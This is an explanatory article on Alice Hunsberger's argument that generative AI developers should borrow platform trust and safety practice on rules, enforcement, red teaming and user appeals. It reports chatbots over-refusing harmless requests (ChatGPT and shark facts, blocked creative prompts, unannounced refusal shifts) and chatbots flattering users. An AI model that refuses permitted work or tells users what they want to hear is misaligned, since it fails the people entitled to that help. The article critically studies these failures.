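# Alice Hunsberger on what generative AI companies can learn from platform trust and safety

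## Who is Alice Hunsberger, and what does trust and safety work involve?

Alice Hunsberger is a trust and safety executive and writer. She first moderated an online community in 2002 and now leads trust and safety at Musubi, which sells AI moderation software. Trust and safety is the work of dealing with harmful or unwanted content and behaviour on a digital product, and the term also refers to the teams that do it. Hunsberger argues that companies building generative AI (chatbots and other systems that produce text or images on request) have run into problems that social platforms have worked on for years, and should use what those platforms learned.

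Outsiders notice moderation, but the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA) also includes in the field people who tackle fraud, process requests from the police and build software to automate a product's rules. When Hunsberger started, few users knew that any of these jobs existed. She told Navaroli (2025), in *Through to Thriving*, that explaining their existence used to be exhausting, and that she is now exhausted by having to explain why they are needed.

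### Career and commercial position

The 2002 community was a message board for punks who traded vinyl records from one subgenre of hardcore. Hunsberger described it in Click to Trust's *Alice Hunsberger on Policy, Operations and Building a Successful Career*, a podcast interview from about 2024. As a woman running a very male board, she quickly learned that it needed guidelines and someone to enforce them. The board was pleasant while most members were friends, but it grew and filled up with "edgelords" (people who post to shock), and she quit after a few years.

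Hunsberger took a film degree and edited documentaries until work became scarce in the recession. In 2010 she joined OkCupid, a dating site that a friend had co-founded, as one of its first moderators, working part-time. She stayed ten years and ended up running moderation and customer support. She led the same functions at Grindr, a dating app for LGBTQ people. The Institute for Security and Technology's short biography, *Alice Hunsberger*, credits her with automation and policy work there leading up to the company's stock market listing. Her next employer was PartnerHero, which supplies outsourced moderators. She already knew the firm because Grindr was a client, as she explained in PartnerHero's *Introducing Alice Hunsberger*.

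Hunsberger next went to Musubi, whose founder is a former chief technology officer of Grindr and OkCupid, according to a company press release (Musubi, 2025). Grindr is also a customer, as is the social network Bluesky, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musubi, AI content moderation startup, raises $5 million in seed funding*. Google's promotional case study, *Gemini AI empowers Musubi to build a new era of online trust*, lists AI companies among the businesses Musubi aims to serve.

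Hunsberger has a commercial interest in the subject, because an AI company that decides it needs trust and safety methods is a possible customer for her employer. The same caution applies to what she said while she worked at PartnerHero, which also sold moderation. Her interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and much of it rests on what she saw at OkCupid and Grindr, before she worked for companies that sell moderation.

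Her views are spread across a newsletter, podcasts and interviews. She writes *Trust & Safety Insider*, a Monday edition of *Everything in Moderation*, which the journalist Ben Whitelaw founded and edits. It was new in spring 2024, when she and Whitelaw discussed it in *Watch Out, AI is Getting More Persuasive*, an episode of Ctrl-Alt-Speech, a podcast about online speech. She said there that his editing made it much better than what she posts on LinkedIn over her first coffee. The Integrity Institute, an association of people who do trust and safety work, recounted in *Presenting* that the podcast *Trust in Tech* began when she persuaded fellow members to make it. Other members now host it as well. Her interviews are looser than the newsletter, and she often thinks aloud in them.

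### One reported message

Suppose a man on a dating app writes to a woman he has never met: "You look incredible in the second photo. What are you doing tonight?" She reports him for harassment. The case is invented, but Hunsberger has described most of its difficulties from experience.

The app's policy, meaning its written rules on what users may and may not do, bans harassment, but someone has to decide whether this message breaks it. Hunsberger told Click to Trust that she had seen people report one message as harassment and welcome a nearly identical one from somebody else, which then led to a long and happy conversation. The difference was whether they found the sender attractive. A rule can't depend on that, because the sender can't know it beforehand. As Hunsberger asked, "how is the person sending the message supposed to comply with that?" A workable rule has to rest on facts the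 sender can know, such as whether the other person has already said no. When Hunsberger rewrote Grindr's guidelines for the second time, she spent much of the effort describing how users should approach each other, and she agreed with the interviewer that this amounted to teaching adults about consent.

Rules on stated dating preferences raise a related problem. A member of a minority who wants to date only people of the same background, to feel safe and understood, is different from a white user who writes "only white people", even though the two statements have the same form. Hunsberger asked how to write a policy that distinguishes between them and that moderators can still apply.

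The next step is detection. Here the woman reports the message to the app, though software could have found it first. Musubi's tool PolicyAI, as Google describes it, sends a piece of content to a language model together with the platform's own rules and gets back a label, a severity score and the reasoning. Staff can change the rules in minutes without retraining a model. The case study reports F1 scores of 90 to 95% in three recent pilots. F1 combines the share of flagged items that were real violations with the share of real violations that the software flagged. These are the company's own figures, and they measure agreement with answers that somebody has treated as correct. Reasonable people would disagree about the correct answer for a message like this one, so a high score is little evidence of whether the software handles it well.

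On many platforms, software handles the routine cases and people decide the hard ones, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. In All Tech Is Human's *Alice Hunsberger profile interview*, Hunsberger said she was particularly passionate about designing such systems, because they free staff for high-stakes cases and for fixing causes "instead of moderating one-by-one". The man's message goes to a human reviewer, who reads one compliment and one invitation, sees no earlier refusal in the thread, and finds no violation.

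That decision is enforcement, which means that people, software or both apply the policy to an actual case. If the reviewer had decided the other way, the result might have been a warning or a ban.

The app then sends the woman a notice. "We found no violation" would satisfy a minimal duty to reply, but it wouldn't tell her what does count as harassment. According to the summary of Integrity Institute's *Bonus*, a *Trust in Tech* episode on policy, Hunsberger stressed clear communication with users. Notices are part of transparency, which means telling users and the public what the rules are, how the company applies them and how often. Companies usually inform the public through a transparency report, where the woman's complaint would be counted in a total. TSPA's *Trust & Safety Fundamentals* defines this report as a document in which an internet company discloses key metrics about its enforcement.

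She appeals, explaining that she blocked this man a week ago and he has come back under a new account, which the first reviewer didn't know. A second reviewer checks the history, confirms it and bans him. He is notified and can appeal too. The message is the same one the first reviewer saw, but the history changes the decision. Asked about flirting and harassment, Hunsberger said that everything depends on context, and that examining context properly takes a lot of time. A company that wants cheap, fast decisions will be tempted to skip it.

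The last stage is revision. The first reviewer followed the policy exactly, but the policy had a gap. Hunsberger described this pattern to Click to Trust from the vendor's side. Outsourced moderators apply the rules to the letter and score 99 out of 100 on quality checks, while the client sees complaints and wonders why the moderators got it wrong. Her remedy is to tell moderators why each rule exists, so that they can notice and report when a rule doesn't serve its purpose. She admitted that companies often outsource precisely to avoid that investment. (She was working for an outsourcer at the time, and vendors benefit when clients invest more in them.) In the invented case, an easy fix is to count contact from a new account after a block as harassment, whatever the message says. A sender can obey that rule because he knows he has made a second account.

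Platforms can also loosen their rules when they revise them. Speaking to Navaroli about platforms that had dropped protections, Hunsberger objected most to how carelessly they had done it. She said a company that adopts hateful policies should at least "measure what their impact is gonna be and own up to it".

Some trust and safety work happens before anyone files a report. In AI, a guardrail is a limit built into or around a model to stop harmful requests or answers. Red teaming means deliberately attacking or misusing a product to test it before others do. Tech Policy Press' *Alice Hunsberger* lists red teaming among her areas of experience. On Ctrl-Alt-Speech in 2024, she gave an example of what happens without it. X, formerly Twitter, had begun displaying "twitter.com" in users' posts as "x.com" without changing the underlying links. A scammer could register "netflitwitter.com", and it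 would appear in posts as "netflix.com". X reversed the change, and some users registered such addresses themselves to keep scammers from using them. Hunsberger argued that someone who had spent years fighting scammers would have objected immediately if they had been invited to the meeting.

### Safety, privacy and self-expression

To ban the returning man, the app had to keep a record of who blocked whom, and it needed an identifier, perhaps a phone number or a device ID, to link his second account to his first. That protects the woman but reduces everyone's privacy. A stricter rule against compliments from strangers would require less data, but it would silence many people who are using the app as intended, to flirt harmlessly.

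Hunsberger explains such choices with a triangle whose corners are privacy, safety and self-expression. She told Click to Trust that a platform can't go all the way into one corner without compromising the other two. Its place in the triangle depends on its users, the country, the kind of product and the philosophy of its founders and chief executive. Services that bring strangers together in person, including Airbnb and DoorDash in her account, tend to favour safety and restrict speech more than a discussion site would. This is because the possible harm is greater, and there is often no proof on the platform when something goes wrong at a meeting.

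Of the two dating apps Hunsberger worked for, OkCupid put safety first, while Grindr gave far more weight to privacy because some governments treat being queer as a crime. By her account, having Grindr's logo on a phone can get a user arrested. A database of queer people would also be dangerous if malicious people obtained it, even if Grindr itself never misused it. She gave that risk as the reason the US government ordered Grindr's Chinese owner to sell the app.

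"Privacy is safety for a lot of folks," Hunsberger said of Grindr's users. If so, the triangle's privacy and safety corners are not always opposed. A later episode listed on Integrity Institute's *Trust in Tech* takes up the same framework and discusses cases where putting privacy first helps keep a community safe. The conflict is perhaps better described as one between people. Hunsberger gives the example of two users whose precautions get in each other's way. One must stay anonymous because his family would throw him out, while the other lives openly in San Francisco and won't meet anyone who hides his face.

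Hunsberger does not think a platform can settle this on users' behalf. She thinks it should give them a wide set of tools and teach them to judge their own risks, because schemes that seem good in theory tend to fail the marginalised users whom nobody consulted. This is persuasive for the anonymous man and the San Franciscan, who can each make an informed choice. It is less persuasive for the woman in the invented case. She used the tool she had, the block button, but only the company could see that the new stranger was the person she had blocked.

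Hunsberger has the same difficulty with AI. In Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *Live at TrustCon 2025* (2025), a recording from the field's main conference, she said that thinking about guardrails was a large part of her job, but that she also disliked controls strict enough to block helpful uses. She did not know how to reconcile the two. She also discussed people with body dysmorphia who ask chatbots to rate their looks. She said that "some of these problems are not new", since trust and safety workers had dealt with eating disorders and similar harms "for forever", though never with a bot that reflects back what the user wants to hear. She told All Tech Is Human that trust and safety teams are "now at the forefront of AI governance", and that trust and safety and responsible AI "must be one and the same". Responsible AI is the often separate work of making AI systems fair, explainable and accountable.

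## What should AI developers take from platforms on rules, enforcement and foreseeing abuse?

Platform methods for setting rules, enforcing them and foreseeing abuse are still useful for chatbots, but many are designed for cases where a user has done something wrong. A dating app company, for example, judges messages after users write them. When a chatbot company's own product writes the text, often no user is at fault.

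### Rules

At first, very few people at platforms made the decisions about content. In a conversation that Lawfare published in October 2025, Kevin Frazier recalled a newspaper article about Nicole Wong, "the decider" at Google, who settled many of them by herself. One person's judgement doesn't scale to a large workforce of moderators who all have to reach the same decision, so companies wrote policies down.

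On Ctrl-Alt-Speech at TrustCon 2025, Hunsberger described trust and safety teams as the way "companies put their values into action". In her account, the big platforms had much the same generic policies for years and avoided hard stances, but by 2025 they had begun to diverge. X had gone one way, while Pinterest's chief executive talked about safety constantly and Roblox was sponsoring the conference. She acknowledged that some of this might be publicity.

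Her AI example was Grok, the chatbot built into X. Users were asking Grok whether posts were true. Ashkhen Kazaryan, a free speech lawyer on the same panel, said they made 2.3 million such requests in one week of June 2025. She also described an Al Jazeera report that California's governor had posted two photographs of the National Guard in Los Angeles and Grok had wrongly called them fake.

Hunsberger was more interested in whose views the answers reflected. She took it as known that Grok was checking the posts of Elon Musk, X's owner. She reasoned that if X wants to spread Musk's worldview, a bot that checks his posts is applying the company's values and is roughly what people come to X for. She asked, "is it a feature, is it a bug or is it both", and found it hard to say.

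A written rule would make it easier to tell whether Grok should look up Musk's views. The lookup would be a bug if Grok's policy were to answer disputed questions from independent evidence. If the policy were to give Musk's opinion, it would be a feature, and users could decide whether they wanted such a chatbot. Moderators need some instructions before they can start work, but a model will produce an answer whether or not anyone has decided what it should be. Without a policy, even the developer may not know which of the model's behaviors were deliberate.

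Not everything a model produces expresses its maker's values, though. Mike Masnick, the podcast's host, mentioned that Grok had been calling itself "MechaHitler" a few weeks earlier. That may have followed from a decision about how outspoken Grok should be, but it is hard to believe anyone chose the result. The distinction may also matter in law. At a September 2026 panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do in making a chatbot is expressive, but rejected the idea that all of it is speech or that none of it is.

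Dave Willner, who wrote some of Facebook's earliest content policies and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI, thinks people pay too much attention to values. Willner (2024), in *moderating AI and moderating with AI*, called this "bike shedding", after a story in which a nuclear plant's board spends longer on the colour of the bicycle shed than on reactor safety because everyone has an opinion about colours. He thinks the more important problem is classification, or sorting millions of items correctly under whatever rule the company has chosen.

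He gave the example of breastfeeding photos on Facebook. He said that whether mothers should be able to post them wasn't a very interesting question, but getting moderators to distinguish breastfeeding from other nudity consistently was hard. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its rules listed particular things to remove, plus anything else that was sexually explicit. Moderators began deleting photos of people kissing and holding hands.

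OpenAI had the same trouble with a model. By Willner's account, ChatGPT at launch wouldn't give users facts about sharks, because OpenAI had taught it that violence was bad and it applied the lesson too widely. The problem wouldn't have shown up in a statement of values, only in a set of test questions that included some about sharks.

Willner and Hunsberger disagree less than it seems. Willner expects people to fight more about values as classification improves, since a company that can enforce its rules precisely can no longer blame the outcome on clumsy moderation. AI developers can also test changes to their rules faster than platforms could. Willner compared writing rules for human moderators to astrology, because the author had to guess how they would react to each phrase, and retraining them was slow. A developer can change a sentence in a model's instructions and see the effect on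 thousands of test cases the same day. This makes it easier to write down the reason for each rule and collect the awkward cases alongside it, which is the practice most worth copying.

### Enforcement

When a platform finds a violation, it can remove the post or ban the account. A chatbot developer can ban users too, but if a bot gives a harmful answer to an innocent question, there is nobody to ban. The developer has to change the model, its instructions or the filters around it, and in many companies those have belonged to a different team. Some products need both kinds of enforcement. On the podcast Safe Space, a trust and safety worker at Cantina AI described a social platform where people talk to each other and to bots.

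In her interview with All Tech Is Human, Hunsberger said that trust and safety handled the "what", enforcing policy against bad actors, while responsible AI handled the "how", making sure the technology itself was fair and transparent. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes the two jobs more fully. Responsible AI teams worked to prevent problems by identifying social and ethical risks, improving the data that a model learns from and, after the main training, correcting undesirable behaviour such as flattering users. Trust and safety teams historically worked after the fact, removing content that users had flagged and answering legal requests. They also wrote platform rules and supported users.

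For a hate speech filter, a responsible AI team would check whether it wrongly flagged one group's way of speaking more than another's, and the trust and safety team would decide what happened to the people it flagged. The product could mostly function if the teams worked separately, but the trust and safety team might spend months handling complaints that the responsible AI team could have prevented.

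The separation is harder to defend for a chatbot. Willner explained that developers commonly steer a model by collecting examples of good answers and training the model to produce more like them. Deciding which answers are good is content classification, and it brings all the disagreements moderators have about posts. He said most other controls are moderation techniques applied to the user's request or the model's reply. The people who know how to write a usable rule and the people who train the model are therefore working on the same thing, which makes Hunsberger's case for one function strong here.

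Hunsberger's argument is weaker as a plan for how to organise teams, and the interview does not offer one. Separate teams can check each other. A group that answers for every harmful reply has a reason to block too much, and colleagues with a different brief may be the ones who notice that the model has stopped discussing harmless topics such as sharks. Hunsberger also said that companies often treat trust and safety as a cost centre and leave it short of resources. Merging an underfunded team with another could easily leave the combined team underfunded too. Her argument still requires both kinds of staff to work from the same rules, see the same complaints and have the authority to change the model.

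Some people already move between platform trust and safety and AI safety. Theodora Skeadas, a guest on Inclusion Geeks' *Trust, Safety, and Responsible AI with Theodora Skeadas*, managed Twitter's Global Trust and Safety Council before leading AI red teaming at the non-profit Humane Intelligence. Thorn's *TrustCon 2024 Panel* (2024) features trust and safety leaders at Google and Invoke who had secured their companies' commitment to principles for preventing the use of generative AI for child sexual abuse. But a former TikTok safety worker writing in Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* found that the two communities were often discussing similar issues separately.

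Human review also has to happen at a different point for chatbots than for platforms. On a platform, a person can review a reported message before the company acts. A chatbot replies in private within seconds, so no reviewer could approve each answer first. People can instead write test cases, read samples of conversations, and handle appeals and emergencies. Hunsberger supports human-in-the-loop systems because they free staff to fix the causes of problems, and that reasoning fits this arrangement well.

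Willner's experience shows the risk of treating a human reviewer's decision as the correct answer. At Facebook, he asked 12 full-time employees who had been doing the work for a year to sort child sexual abuse material into categories without consulting each other. They agreed about 40% of the time. With GPT-4, he and his colleagues needed only a week or two to get a model to match his decisions more than 90% of the time. Like Musubi's scores, that figure measures only agreement with a chosen answer. If trained people disagree this much on material that everyone condemns, sending hard cases to a person helps only when that person has more time and context than the software.

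### Foreseeing abuse

Platforms learned to expect users who study the rules to get around them. In 2023, while still at Grindr, Hunsberger asked how far this experience carries over to AI companies in an episode of *Trust in Tech* that she hosted. Her guests were Willner, then OpenAI's head of trust and safety, and Todor Markov, an OpenAI researcher who built moderation tools for ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to Integrity Institute's *GPT4*, they discussed how OpenAI had red-teamed GPT-4, the guests' favourite "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting past a model's guardrails), and the overlap between platform and AI work.

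Her co-host Sahar Massachi, director of the Integrity Institute, drew the firmest conclusion. In the institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, he wrote that the guests were doing recognisable integrity work, the institute's term for trust and safety. They weighed trade-offs, designed for hostile users, and had learned to think about bad behaviour rather than bad text. He also counted AI alignment, the attempt to make models pursue what people intend, as integrity work. His enthusiasm shouldn't be attributed to Hunsberger, who was there to ask the questions. Willner had spent his career at Facebook and Airbnb, and people hired from platforms tend to see platform problems. The episode records what OpenAI's people thought in the year GPT-4 came out, and Willner had left the company by the time of his 2024 talk.

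Red teaming has since become routine. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the primary approach to testing AI models, and the EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. According to Indicator's *How to red team an AI tool for safety*, whose author built a red team at Google, all the major labs use red teaming, but it is "not a panacea". Outsiders also have trouble judging how good the tests are. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing for commercial chatbots.

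Kelley and colleagues asked 43 trust and safety experts a question related to what testers should look for. They ran a six-hour workshop for each of five fields: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Eight to ten people attended each one, from companies, universities and civil society in Asia, Europe and North America. The researchers first taught a short session on generative AI, because they had chosen participants for their knowledge of the harm rather than the technology.

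In all five fields, the experts thought generative AI strengthened both attackers and defenders. It lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and people with little skill can now make convincing propaganda and deepfakes. Defenders hoped to use it to detect harmful content, run investigations, support victims and spare moderators the worst material. The experts expected attackers to gain first and defenders to catch up later, though the details varied by field.

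The paper's background on child safety shows why the order might matter. Platforms find known abuse images by matching them against stored digital fingerprints. This worked tolerably while the same few hundred thousand images kept circulating. In 2023 a single viral meme led to a million reports in one day to the US clearinghouse, which coped only because software could group the copies. A million newly generated images would have no stored fingerprints to match and no copies to group.

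These are forecasts by experts the researchers invited, and four of the five authors work at Google, which makes generative models. The defenders' gains are mostly things the participants hoped to do. The study is also about how AI affects trust and safety work, which is a slightly different question from Hunsberger's about what AI companies should learn from that work. It does support her on one point, that a developer needs people who know each harm well, because the experts' expectations differed between child abuse, scams and elections. A general-purpose red team will miss things. Most people with this specialist knowledge have worked at platforms and safety organisations.

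But red teams look for attackers, and the people in the examples that Hunsberger brought to TrustCon were not attacking anything.

### One question about breakfast

Hunsberger told the TrustCon audience that she used AI to plan balanced meals and count their calories. She said that, as a safety professional, she would tell people not to do that because it would send some of them "down rabbit holes". Her use and her warning are both reasonable, which makes this a good case to work through.

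Suppose two people type the same question into a chatbot: how many calories are in two eggs and a slice of buttered toast? One wants a breakfast that will last until lunch. The other has an eating disorder and is looking for a reason to skip the toast. (The two users are invented.)

If the chatbot refuses, the first user doesn't get a fact that is printed on egg boxes. Hunsberger described this as frustrating and restrictive for a user who only wanted a healthier breakfast. The chatbot would also refuse athletes and people managing diabetes. The second user gains very little, since she can find the number with one search, and a search engine won't check on her. The developer gets a rule that is simple to state and easy to defend to a journalist.

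If the chatbot answers, the first user is satisfied, and the company doesn't need to know anything about either user. The second user gets the number she asked for, then perhaps asks about the eggs without the toast, and then about one egg. A printed label would give only the first number, but a chatbot will keep answering at any hour, in a friendly tone, and may congratulate her on the smaller meal. A moderator who reviewed any one of these answers alone would find no violation.

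The remaining option is for the chatbot to answer with conditions. It gives the figure but doesn't praise eating less. If the conversation turns to skipping meals or punishing oneself for food, it stops giving numbers and talks about getting help instead. This resembles "soft moderation", the use of warnings rather than outright blocks where possible, which researchers recommend in the UChicago Data Science Institute's *Moderation at the Crossroads*.

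A rule with conditions depends on detecting when they apply, and detection is sometimes wrong. If 1,000 people ask about breakfast and 20 of them have an eating disorder, a good detector might catch 16 of the 20, miss four, and wrongly flag 5% of everybody else, which is 49 people. About three-quarters of the 65 people it flags would not have an eating disorder. The chatbot's response to a flag therefore has to be tolerable for a healthy person who phrased something oddly. A gentle change of subject might be tolerable, but a locked account or a lecture on anorexia would not.

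More information would reduce the errors. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* suggests that companies look for usage patterns that signal an unhealthy relationship with a chatbot, and that they copy the "nudge" social networks show after several hours of use. The nudge wouldn't catch the second user, whose questions take ten seconds each. A record of her questions over several weeks might, but the company would be inferring an illness from her private conversations and storing the result. That would reduce her privacy, one corner of Hunsberger's triangle, and many users would rather get an occasional bad answer than give that up.

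Answering with conditions seems the best of the three options for this question, as long as the chatbot relies on what the user says in the conversation and keeps no health file. The company has to accept that it will fail some people. Hunsberger didn't choose between the options on stage and had no way to reconcile guardrails with free use. Her other two examples show why a general formula is hard to find.

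One was the body dysmorphia case, from a *Rolling Stone* report. People with the condition fixate on imagined or minor flaws in their appearance, and some were asking chatbots for brutal ratings of their looks. Hunsberger recalled using Hot or Not, a site where strangers scored each other's photos, as a teenager, and called it a terrible idea. The harm on that site came from other users, whereas here the company's own product supplies it at the user's request. The case for refusing is stronger than with calories, because a brutal rating has far fewer ordinary uses than a calorie count. A developer could have the chatbot decline to score faces but still advise on haircuts.

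The other was therapy. A founder of the mattress company Casper had announced an AI therapy start-up with $93 million in funding. Hunsberger said that many people have no access to mental health care and that AI could change this. She had asked a chatbot what to try after her son's hour-long meltdown. Yet her professional reaction to AI therapy was "that is gonna go so wrong". Anyone writing a ban on therapy would have to decide whether her question about her son was a request for therapy. Conditions also help less here, because the person who most needs the conversation may also be the one it can hurt most, and the chatbot can't separate the useful part from the harmful part.

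She thought these examples all raised the question of whether users could think critically and notice when something wasn't good for them, which she said the US neither teaches nor supports. Masnick went further and argued that society expects too much of technology companies, which can't block the bad uses without also blocking some good ones. Both are right that education would help, but it would help least with these examples, because an eating disorder or body dysmorphia affects the judgement that users would need.

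## What do AI companies owe users in openness and appeals?

Some users will disagree with any rule a chatbot follows, whether on calories or anything else. When that happens on a platform, Hunsberger wants the company to explain itself. According to the Integrity Institute's summary, her policy episode of *Trust in Tech* covered clear communication, the effects of policy on a community, and the need to update rules for new technologies. Her newsletter has also covered the Digital Services Act, the EU law that gives platform users a right to reasons and appeals. Ctrl-Alt-Speech listed that edition as "The DSA article you didn't know about, but should".

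She also wants users to have some control over what they see. On stage at TrustCon 2025, in the Ctrl-Alt-Speech recording, she praised Discord and Bluesky for their work on moderation by users. She said that tools for shaping one's own experience had only just become technically possible, and that they could make trust and safety "a back and forth with users" as well as a central department. Masnick, the host, added that outsiders can build their own feeds and moderation systems for Bluesky, so people can choose an approach they like. (Bluesky is a customer of Hunsberger's employer, and Masnick sits on its board.)

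Anne Collier of the Net Safety Collaborative, speaking from the audience, liked the idea but doubted that it would keep children safe. Another audience member said that people can't easily leave a platform while their friends are still on it. This is less of a problem for chatbots, because a user can switch without persuading anyone else to. Kazaryan, the lawyer on the panel, suggested that AI companies decide what kind of model to offer and users pick the one they want. But users can choose sensibly only if they can find out how each model will treat them.

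Hunsberger has apparently never said in public how appeals against AI companies should work, so applying her views to them is an inference.

### What a chatbot user can see

On a platform, users appeal decisions about a particular post or account, which a second reviewer can restore. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation* points out that with a chatbot "there is no post to take down", only a response that the model is still generating.

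Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a scene where one character stabs another. If the chatbot refuses, she at least knows it. She can rephrase the request or press a thumbs-down button, though she may not know which rule she broke. A formal appeal wouldn't help her much with the chapter, because by the time anyone replied, she would have written the scene herself or asked another chatbot.

The chatbot might instead write a scuffle in which nobody gets hurt. The novelist could easily conclude that the chatbot is a poor writer, and that may be true. But companies also reserve the right to change answers, and users can't contest a change they haven't noticed. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, Anthropic's policy allows it to "block or modify model outputs" when a request breaks the rules.

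A company can also downgrade a request without telling the user. In June 2026, Anthropic said its AI would start telling users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Without such a notice, a user has no reason to look for an appeal, although the notice itself isn't one.

Changes over time are the hardest to see. The novelist may get her stabbing scene in July and a refusal in September, and not know whether the company changed its policy or she phrased the request differently. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system to detect such changes from outside the companies. They asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, and reran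 the same requests on a regular schedule. The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the time.

GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. Other changes came without an announcement. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill on mailing the pills. The researchers did not establish why either change happened. Few people ask a chatbot to recite Wikipedia, so the percentages are a poor measure of refusals in ordinary use, but the method detects changes that a single user would have almost no chance of proving.

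The most useful appeal against a refused or weakened answer is probably a request to review the model's behaviour. A reviewer who agreed with the novelist could add her original prompt to the developer's test questions, and the company could tell her when the model passed. The reviewer would have to read her conversation, so she should choose whether to send it.

### Complaints from users

The best evidence on how AI companies treat these disputes comes from *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, a 2025 University of Chicago study by Gao, Chen and colleagues. They read the published policies of 14 American products that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and Midjourney. They collected 51 web pages in late 2024 and found moderation rules on 44 of them. At least two researchers coded each page by topic.

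The policies were thorough about what users may not do, but much less so about how users can report problems or appeal decisions. All 14 products banned attempts to get around their restrictions, and 12 made users liable for both their inputs and the resulting outputs. Apart from copyright complaints, only five products described a general way to report bad output. Five clearly described a way to appeal without legal action, and most of those appeals covered only account restrictions. The image generator DreamStudio told users who were unhappy with a blurred picture to try another prompt.

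For the other half of the study, the researchers searched seven Reddit forums about six of the products. They found 1,123 relevant posts with 33,465 comments, and analysed a random sample of 130 posts and their 3,839 comments. They covered only creative work, such as fiction and art, and general opinions on moderation.

Users of all six products gave examples of moderation stopping plainly malicious requests, such as pornography and scams, but also complained that it ignored the context of creative work. Users of five products described blocks on harmless requests, inconsistent decisions and poor explanations. One user said an image generator wouldn't accept "headshot" in a request for a portrait, presumably because the word can also mean a shooting. Another couldn't get a picture of Batman marrying Catwoman, although a request for two other superheroes marrying worked.

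Asking the chatbot why it had refused a request often made things worse. ChatGPT blocked one of four pencil sketches of foxes and, when the user asked why, said it didn't know. Other users got explanations that made no sense. A separate filter may have stopped the request, in which case the chatbot can only guess why. A platform moderator can at least report the reason for a decision. If an AI company wants to explain a refusal, the explanation has to come from the system that refused the request.

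Users complained about appeals for three of the six products. One user said it took five months to recover an account that OpenAI had banned over image requests. Another had received so many warnings "for nothing" that they stopped using the tool.

These posts can't show how often moderation goes wrong. People go to Reddit when something annoys them, and some who say their request was harmless will be mistaken or lying. "Five of six products" means that the complaint came up for five products, whether from one user or hundreds. The study also describes products as they were in 2024. It is better evidence of what goes wrong for users than of how often, and the complaints closely resemble ones that platforms have received for years.

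A ChatGPT user asked how anyone was "supposed to know all of the 'no' words" when each mistake counted towards a hidden limit. Hunsberger makes almost the same objection to rules that people can't know they are breaking.

Gao and colleagues recommend putting all the rules for generated content on one page. They want companies to tell users at which stage a request failed and which rule it may have broken, and to give clear steps for feedback and appeals. Where a filter is likely to be wrong, they suggest that it issue a warning, mask the content or offer a modified version instead of blocking the request. The novelist might then get her scene behind a warning. A modified version would need a label, because otherwise she couldn't tell whether a filter had changed the scene or the chatbot had written it badly.

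They also suggest publishing any list of banned words, which is harder to accept. TSPA's *Policy Development* explains that platforms often have a public overview of their rules and an internal document on exactly how to apply them. A full list would help the person who wanted a portrait, but also anyone looking for a synonym that isn't blocked. Telling users which word stopped their request would solve most of the problem for honest users and reveal less of the list.

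Their proposal for adjustable filters comes closest to what Hunsberger liked about Bluesky. A horror writer could allow more violence, and other users less. The researchers recognise that malicious users and children might misuse the settings, so they suggest adding parental controls and limiting the option to people with a clean record. Adjustable filters work well for fiction but poorly for somebody with body dysmorphia, who might use them to get harsher ratings.

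### Appeal routes and the Digital Services Act

The largest AI companies now offer appeals, mainly against action on accounts. OpenAI tells users who have lost an account to follow the link in its email or fill in a form, giving their user ID and any relevant context. It accepts appeals against warnings the same way, according to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*. Users banned by Anthropic must log in to reach its appeal form. They can still delete their accounts and, with some restrictions, export their data. Anthropic takes complaints about warnings by email. Neither company's instructions explain how to appeal against a refusal to answer.

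Having an appeal form doesn't guarantee a useful reply. A developer in Kazakhstan wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, that the company had closed his organisation's account in March 2026 without naming a violation, rejected his appeal within a day and said it would consider no more. A user who admitted breaking the rules of Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool, got a notice inviting him to appeal, and posted *How to file an appeal to unlock access to the service* to ask where. Both accounts are one-sided, and the companies may have had good reasons for the bans, but banned users should still be able to find the appeal form.

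Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 decisions. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025. No AI Lockout, a campaign about lost accounts, cites the company's figures of 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for that same period. About one appeal in 24 succeeded in the first period and one in 31 in the second. Either nearly all the bans were correct or the reviews were not very thorough, and the totals can't show which.

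Most banned accounts probably belong to people who never meant to appeal. In an earlier half-year, bans fell to 690,000 while appeals barely changed, at 35,000, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). But in the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months, according to the July update of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). If users appealed at the same rate as in late 2025, they would file about 400,000 appeals. Anthropic warns of slow replies on its appeals page and attributes them to a recent launch and more email.

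The Digital Services Act requires more of platforms. Article 17 requires a company that hosts users' content to give specific reasons when it removes or demotes a post or suspends an account for breaking the rules, and to say whether it used automated means. Under Article 20, all but the smallest online platforms must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and may not leave the outcome to software alone. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform. The help pages from OpenAI and Anthropic set no deadline for a reply and mention no outside body. The Kazakh developer's notice, as he described it, would also fall short of Article 17, though the Act doesn't cover him because he isn't a user in the EU.

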